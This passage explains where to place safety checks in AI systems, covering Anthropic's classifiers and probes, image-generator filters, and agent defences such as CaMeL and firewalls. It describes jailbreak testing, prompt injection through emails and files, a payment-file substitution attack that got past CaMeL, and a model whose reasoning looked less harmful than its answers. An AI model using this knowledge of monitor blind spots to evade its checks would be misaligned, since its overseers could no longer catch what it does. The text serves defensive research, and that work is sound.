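"Leave it overnight and add more in the morning" could be advice about bread dough or about something dangerous, depending on the question. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the model's output. Testers found answers that looked harmless on their own but harmful when read with the question.

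Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together while the model is still writing. In the notation for semantic gaps, this changes r(x) by giving the filter the context it lacked. The existing input classifier could classify exchanges without special training.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, because a larger model now checked every answer. The two-stage cascade cut this compute by a factor of 5.4, although more than half of the reduction came from newer models and other efficiency improvements. Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe that reads activations from all the layers of the guarded model.

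A probe of this kind needs little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe was harder, because it has to judge an answer before the answer is finished, while each training label applies to a whole exchange. An exchange that becomes harmful in its last sentence may begin exactly like a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't trigger it, and then weight each position t in the training calculation by

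wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the averaged score, τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores, and the sum runs over all positions s. If three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 3, and τ is 1, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without being penalised for it. In harmless exchanges, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

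In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines both scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
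|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe and separate classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the first published system added 23.7%.

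Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. But the version with separate classifiers in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the exchange classifier and the probe were added. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Still, 0.05% is only 500 refusals in a million requests, and some of those may have been justified.

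The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, and no tester found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail it would give unguarded. But a system no more robust than the separate classifiers would do this well by chance about one time in seven. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments to testers during the testing. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across many questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

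### Does sharing a representation mean sharing its blind spots?

Because a probe depends on the same activations as the generator, it can misinterpret a request in the same way, which can help it predict what the generator will do. For example, CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding. Suppose a picture service for nervous children forbids dogs, and someone asks for a garden with no dog in it. A filter that understands the sentence correctly passes the prompt, but the generator may draw a dog anyway. A filter that uses CLIP's embedding is more likely to misread the sentence as the generator does, and so to predict the dog and block the prompt.

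Sharing the generator's representation is a weakness when that representation lacks the information the policy depends on. For example, an image generator might draw an invented official who looks exactly like a real mayor. If nothing in the generator's activations connects the face with the mayor, a probe can't detect the resemblance. A separate filter that compares the picture with photographs of officials could still find the match.

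A probe might also miss the same harmful requests that the generator fails to refuse. If a request is so unusual that the activations don't mark it as harmful, the model may answer it and the probe may pass it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that internal representations are at best proxies for whether content is permissible, and can be wrong or open to attack like other machine-learning methods. Anthropic considers internal representations much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. Both could be right, since a signal can be hard to manipulate and still be imperfect.

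The best evidence favours using a probe and a separate classifier together. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier adversarial testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. They chose the weights using the same test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well. Kramár and colleagues also got the best accuracy for little compute by pairing probes with language models instructed to act as classifiers.

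These comparisons show that probes and separate classifiers have partly different blind spots, but they don't measure how many a probe shares with the model it reads. To find out, a developer could collect forbidden requests that the model answered and ones it refused, then compare the probe's recall on the two groups. Much lower recall on the answered requests would suggest that the probe tends to fail when the model's safety training fails. Running a separate classifier on the same requests would show whether the answered ones were harder for any filter to judge.

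## Where should the checks sit?

A capable filter can still miss a forbidden picture if it sits in the wrong place, because it can check only what reaches it. Two engineering principles for placing checks, both older than language models, also apply to AI pipelines. Complete mediation means checking every route, and the end-to-end argument is that a check belongs where the necessary information is available.

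### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for controlling who can access stored information. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

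In an AI pipeline, the equivalent of an access is any step that produces content or takes an action. The picture service might generate pictures through its main text box, a "try again" button, an editing tool and an interface for other programs. If engineers attach the picture filter to only three of these, pictures made through the fourth go unchecked. Reusing an old verdict for the "try again" button is also risky, because the generator may draw a different face from the prompt that the filter already approved.

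A check positioned to cover more of an agent's actions can have less information with which to judge them. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect, and worked out which a check in each position would cover. A simple gateway, which inspects calls to web-based tools, covers one route, and checks in the agent's own software cover five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13, but it receives only low-level events such as a program opening a file or contacting an address. In the office example, it might record a connection to the mail server without receiving the sentence about the £60,000 post. Actual coverage can also be much lower than the position allows. The kernel-level product in the tests checked 7 of 15 actions.

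Even checking every route would not close a semantic gap. Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind checks that compare a request with a list of permissions, which gives a definite answer, but no such list can determine whether a drawn face resembles a real singer. Saltzer and Schroeder also described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to review the design. For example, a developer might reasonably decide not to check a tool that only looks up the weather.

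### The end-to-end argument

Some functions need knowledge that only the application at the ends of a system has. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that the middle of the system cannot provide such functions completely.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The disk may return bad data, a program may copy it wrongly, the network may lose packets, or a machine may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. The copying program should therefore read the new file back from the second disk, calculate a checksum and compare it with the original's, which catches an error wherever it arose. If the checksums differ, the program starts again.

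A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed what can happen without the final comparison. It verified a checksum each time data travelled between two gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to correct their files by hand from old listings.

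An AI pipeline can fail in the same way. Filters may correctly approve the request, the rewritten prompt and any search results, and the image model may then add a famous face. Only a check on the finished picture comes after every step that could have added the face.

Early checks can still save work, even if they're imperfect. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives intact only 37% of the time, so the copying program would often have to start again. Correcting some of the errors along the way makes restarts less frequent. Similarly, a prompt filter can save the picture service from drawing pictures that it would then block.

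This comparison understates the value of early checks in an AI pipeline. A good checksum almost never misses an error, but image filters miss many violations, and the prompt layer of ChatGPT Images 2.0 caught some that the image layer missed. The comparison also holds only if the system can try again. An agent can't unsend an email, for example, so its final check has to come just before it acts.

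Saltzer and colleagues warn that identifying the ends takes care. In a live phone call, resending damaged packets causes disruptive pauses, and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something. The listener to a recorded message can't ask, and a short delay in storing it does no harm, so the network should do more to ensure accuracy. Similarly, the end for the picture service is the finished picture if the policy forbids making a likeness, but the publishing tool if the policy forbids only publishing one.

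### Six places for a check

Suppose the picture service still forbids likenesses of public figures but adds a tool that posts pictures to public web pages. The table compares six places where the service could check for these likenesses.

| Where the check runs | What it receives | What it lacks | Delay | Does it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw request | The user's own words | Anything added later | Low, and it can overlap with rewriting | Yes, if the pipeline waits for the verdict |
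| After rewriting | The new prompt | Names and intentions the rewriter removed | Low, but it starts only after the rewrite | Yes |
| Generator's exact input | The final prompt, attached images and any conversation the generator uses | How the generator will interpret them | Higher if there are images or a long history | Yes |
| Inside the generator | Activations or an unfinished picture | Information the generator doesn't represent, and late details | Under a millisecond for some probes | Usually, because generation can stop partway |
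| Output | The finished picture or text | The request, unless the pipeline supplies it | High, because the generator must finish first | Yes for content the service holds back, no for actions already taken |
| Tool with a side effect | The proposed action and its content | Earlier steps, unless the pipeline supplies them | Small for each call, but it adds up | Yes, if the tool waits |

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that output checks take more time and computation than input checks because they depend on the model's output and have more data to process. Checks on tool calls can be quick when they only apply fixed rules. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites one with a median delay of 53 milliseconds.

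Now a user types: "Draw a famous singer on a stadium stage and post it to our fan club's page." The service could check this request at each of the six places:

1. The raw request names nobody, so a name filter passes it. A stricter filter could refuse every "famous singer", but it would also refuse many requests that would have produced invented faces.
2. The rewriter produces "a celebrated vocalist in a silver jacket, lit by spotlights". There is still no name. If the rewriter had looked one up, this check could have caught it.
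3. The generator's exact input includes a concert photograph that the user uploaded earlier in the conversation. A check that examines images as well as text may recognise the singer. Without the photograph, this check would have no more to go on than the one before it.
4. Inside the generator, a probe may find that the prompt's embedding resembles those of prompts that name real singers. A check on the unfinished picture might find a face, though perhaps one still too blurred to identify.
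5. The finished picture shows a face that a recognition program can match. The service withholds it, so neither the user nor the fan club receives it.
6. If the output check misses the face, the posting tool offers another chance. The check there receives the picture together with its caption, and the caption might be "See her live on Saturday!" with the singer's name. It can stop publication, but the user may already have a copy.

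The best places for checks depend on the request. When a request names the little-known member of parliament, the check on the raw request might be the only one to succeed, because the rewriter could remove the name before any later check runs.

### The case for checking early

People who favour early checks point out that a request can reveal the user's intent more clearly than the result does. Refusing early also stops an agent before it acts and avoids generating output that the service would block.

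The computing saved by an early check depends on how often it blocks a request. Suppose checking a prompt uses 1 unit of computing and generating a picture uses 100. For 1,000 requests, the check uses 1,000 units. If it blocks 50 of them, it saves the 5,000 units those pictures would have used. If it blocks fewer than 10, it uses more than it saves. Most services receive few forbidden requests, so saving computing may be a weak reason to check prompts before generating pictures. It is a better reason for video, which takes far more computing to generate.

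A more serious problem is that an early filter can only predict what the generator will produce, so a strict one will block some requests that would have produced harmless pictures. Even a request made with bad intentions may produce a safe picture if the generator is well trained.

Early filters can avoid much of this problem by refusing only the most obvious cases and leaving the rest to later checks. A filter used this way is still useful, but it can't be sufficient on its own.

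### The case for checking the result

A check on the output does not have to predict what the generator will produce, and it can be more reliable than a check on the model's written reasoning. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) scored the harmfulness of both the reasoning and the final answers on a scale from 1 to 5. In one test, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 3.28 and its final answers averaged 4.19, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have underestimated how harmful the answers were.

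An agent may do damage before it sends its final message, but some developers still put their main check at that point. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a guard that runs just before the agent's reply and reads the full record of what the agent did. It runs there because long tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, and checking each one would slow the agent down.

The delay depends on the check. At 53 milliseconds each, 100 checks add 5.3 seconds, which is minor if the task takes several minutes. A guard model that takes a full second per check would add 100 seconds. A developer could use quick rules for most tool calls and reserve the guard model for tools that send, delete or buy something. *AgentWall* (2026) checks proposed commands just before they run, and presents this as a complement to filters on the model's input and output.

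A check can also run after the action. *S³* (2026) tests AIR, an incident-response system that looks for unsafe changes after a tool has run and tries to repair them. Such a system could restore a deleted file from a backup, but it could not recall an email that someone has already read.

For agents, "check the result" is good advice only if "the result" means the exact action the agent proposes to take. By the same reasoning, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

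### The case for judging both together

A request and its result can each look harmless when checked separately, so Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. For images, a joint check could compare the face in the picture with a name in the request, which would help identify little-known politicians.

But context can also make a check too lenient. Suppose a user writes that the singer in the picture is a cousin who looks like her. A person might reasonably believe this, and a model that reads the explanation may be less likely to flag the picture. A check that received only the picture would still flag the face. Joint checks are also among the slowest, because they have to wait for the output and process more material.

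A service can deal with the first problem by separating rules that depend on context from those that don't. If a picture is forbidden whatever the explanation, the filter should judge it without seeing the request. For rules that depend on context, such as one that allows educational medical drawings, it is better to judge the picture and request together. The extra delay seems worth accepting for those rules, because neither the picture nor the request alone contains enough information to apply them.

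### The case for training the generator

If the generator rarely produces anything forbidden, the filters have less to catch. The generator can also produce something better than a refusal, such as a picture of an invented singer. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 produced far fewer violations than the instant mode, which suggests that the generator's own behaviour can do much to prevent them.

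Training has practical limits. Xu and colleagues point out that it is expensive to repeat and may not keep up with new kinds of attack. A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it. The violations that remain after training may also be the hardest for filters to catch, as they seemed to be in thinking mode. These are good reasons to keep the filters, but training still matters because a safer generator would not produce the outputs that a filter has to block.

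Xu and colleagues propose a way to influence a model without retraining it, called Safety Context Injection. A guard examines the request first. If the request is clearly unsafe, the guard refuses it. Otherwise, the guard writes a short report on the risks, and the system puts this report in front of the user's request:

model's input = safety report + original request.

An ordinary filter reduces its analysis to a yes or no, and the generator never receives the reasons. Here the generator gets the guard's assessment and can take it into account. In the picture service, the assessment might include a warning that "famous singer" could produce a real person's likeness. The rewriter could then describe an invented face instead of refusing.

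The paper tests two kinds of guard. One is a small model that classifies the request in a single pass. The other is an agent that can use several tools, such as a classifier and a program that extracts names, before it writes a longer report. The following averages are for the model Qwen3-Thinking on five sets of adversarial prompts:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmfulness of answers, from 1 to 5 |
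|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89% | 2.25 |
| Single-pass guard | 54% | 1.44 |
| Agent guard, first version | 25% | 1.10 |
| Agent guard, second version | 29% | 1.04 |

The results are probably better than the attack success rates suggest. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer showed no sign of refusing or redirecting the request. On one set of prompts, 82% of attacks succeeded without any guard, yet the answers' average harmfulness score was the lowest possible. The harmfulness scores are therefore more informative, and they improved a great deal. These figures combine requests the guard refused with those the model answered after reading a report, so they don't measure the effect of the report alone.

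The method also can't make up for what the guard fails to recognize. If the guard doesn't flag "famous singer", its report will describe the request as safe, which might even make the generator less careful.

### Restricting what components can pass on

All these filters permit anything they have no reason to refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses anything it has no reason to permit. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

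Several agent designs apply this idea by limiting what one component can pass to another. They mainly address prompt injection through web pages, emails and files.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) presents an early version called f-secure, which divides an agent into a planner and an executor. The planner is a language model that chooses each step, and the executor carries out the steps and may handle any data. A security monitor labels every piece of information as trusted or untrusted and gives the planner only trusted information.

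Suppose a user asks the agent to read all emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The agent finds two emails from colleagues, which mention budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from a stranger, which contains planted instructions. The planner receives only the first two and decides to notify the manager. If the agent merges a trusted file with an untrusted one, the monitor labels the new file untrusted. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a much older system, ADEPT, that used a similar rule for secrecy, giving each new file the highest secrecy level among its inputs.

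With GPT-4 Turbo, f-secure reduced successful attacks on a benchmark from 28.7% to zero. It completed tasks as accurately as an ordinary agent on two tests of tool use and slightly more accurately on a third. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on one test fell from 80% to 60%. The security checks took less than a millisecond per step, while the model took one to three seconds to plan each step. The design fails when a legitimate decision depends on an untrusted source. If the $1,024 budget had come from an outside supplier, the planner could not have acted on it.

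### CaMeL and the cost of strict rules

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also keeps planning away from untrusted data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it uses two models and a program that enforces the rules between them:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a computer program.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted data, such as emails, and returns values that the plan needs. It can't call any tools.
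3. The program that runs the plan tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

Each value carries a label listing its sources and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Suppose the plan is to find a colleague's address in some notes and email her a confidential summary. Text planted in the notes might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. But the planted text could not add a step to the plan, and the policy could refuse to send the summary to an address from an untrusted source.

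Reports differ widely on how much performance CaMeL loses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it performs tasks about as well as ordinary agents, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest". But in *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks. With its policy checks on, it succeeded in only 18 of the 48 attempts, about half the rate without them. The checks blocked every attack in the completed runs.

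The choice of tasks and policies probably explains much of this difference. Some of the banking tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file, which a strict policy forbids. Another system, TypeGuard, had a similar loss on workplace chat tasks, completing 15 of 21 without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers noted that many of those tasks needed data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow. Some tasks are also incompatible with the basic design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes tasks whose steps come from untrusted data, such as when a user asks an agent to follow a downloaded guide.

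Garby and colleagues tried to recover the lost tasks with an explicit exception called an endorsement. The plan can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as good enough to act on, and the system records this decision. Their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. They also proved in Lean that their program propagates its labels correctly.

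About two-thirds of the attacks were relatively easy to stop, because they needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. The two successful attacks targeted the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels correctly marked the file as untrusted, but the task required the agent to trust it, so only a judgement about the file's meaning could have helped.

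### A firewall with a closed vocabulary

An assistant that negotiates with other companies' agents can't finish its plan in advance, because the plan depends on their replies. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, restrict the replies instead. Suppose a hotel's agent writes, "Our gorgeous deluxe room is €120 a night, but you must book within the hour!" The firewall handles this in three stages:

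1. A language model converts the message into named fields, such as a room type of "deluxe" and a nightly price of 120.
2. An ordinary program compares each field with a fixed specification. It accepts only listed names, listed values and the right types of data, and it deletes everything else.
3. The program replaces free text, such as the hotel's name, with a label like "hotel_1". It restores the real name when the assistant replies.

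The closed vocabulary has no field for pressure to book within the hour, so that pressure never reaches the assistant. The language model in the first stage can make errors or be manipulated, but the verifier in the second stage still rejects anything outside the vocabulary. In the tests, these vocabularies had 112 to 217 fields per subject. A second firewall makes the user's personal data less precise before the assistant receives it, for example by changing an exact age to "adult".

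Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the two firewalls with 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 60% to 3% for attempts to manipulate the assistant, and from 85% to 10% for attempts to obtain private information. The assistants did their tasks about as well with the firewalls as without them. When attackers tried to manipulate the assistant in travel planning, GPT-5 covered 97.0% of the required goals with the firewalls and 95.4% without them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.3% to 86.9%. Both differences could be due to chance. The comparison may also understate how much the firewalls hinder the task, since blocking manipulation should itself make the task easier.

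Most of the remaining manipulation consisted of valid offers. An insurer's agent might propose an extra policy the user doesn't need, with every field correct. The verifier also can't detect a false price within the permitted range.

The method works best where a list can cover most of what people need to say. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect it to be harder to use for creative work and open-ended problems, where more of the content must stay free text.

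### When the user makes the harmful request

These designs protect much less against harmful requests from the user. The threat model for f-secure excludes malicious user requests, and Abdelnabi and colleagues note that system-level defences such as CaMeL assume a trusted user. If someone asks the picture service for a forbidden likeness, the request is labelled as trusted, the plan matches it, and no data goes anywhere it shouldn't.

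Fixed rules can still restrict users when they depend on facts a program can look up. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tests agents that help airline customers, some of whom ask for refunds on non-refundable flights. A rule at the refund tool checks the booking record and rejects the call if the ticket is non-refundable, however persuasive the customer is. A rule against drawing celebrities can't be enforced this way, because no record shows whether a newly drawn face resembles one.

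The picture service could apply a closed vocabulary to its own users by replacing the text box with menus for age, hair, clothing and setting, so that nobody could type a name or ask for someone famous. This might suit a website that makes birthday cards, but it would remove most of what people want from an image generator. The generator could still draw a familiar face by accident, so the service would need to check the picture anyway.

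### How false alarms add up

Putting a check at every possible place would also block more legitimate requests. Suppose four checks each wrongly block 0.5% of permitted requests, their errors are independent, and any one of them can refuse. The share of permitted requests that at least one blocks is

1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 1.985%,

or about 2%. In a million permitted requests, that is 19,850 mistaken refusals instead of the 5,000 from a single check. If all four made exactly the same mistakes, the total would stay at 0.5%, but they would then probably miss many of the same violations as well. To keep the total at 0.5% with independent errors, each check could wrongly block only about 0.125%.

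The problem is worse for agents because one task can involve many checks. With the same 0.5% error rate, a legitimate task with 20 checked tool calls has a 9.5% chance that at least one check will interrupt it. This is a good reason to put the most sensitive checks only on tools that can do damage.

A service could instead refuse only when at least two of the four checks raise an alarm. If false alarms are independent, it would then block about 0.015% of permitted requests. If each check also catches 80% of violations independently, recall would fall from 99.8% to 97.3%, which looks like an excellent tradeoff.

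Checks at different places receive different information. When a generator adds a singer's face to a picture from a harmless prompt, the check on the finished picture may be the only one with evidence of the face. A voting rule that requires two alarms would then let the picture through. Voting is therefore better suited to checks that receive the same input, such as two classifiers of the finished picture.
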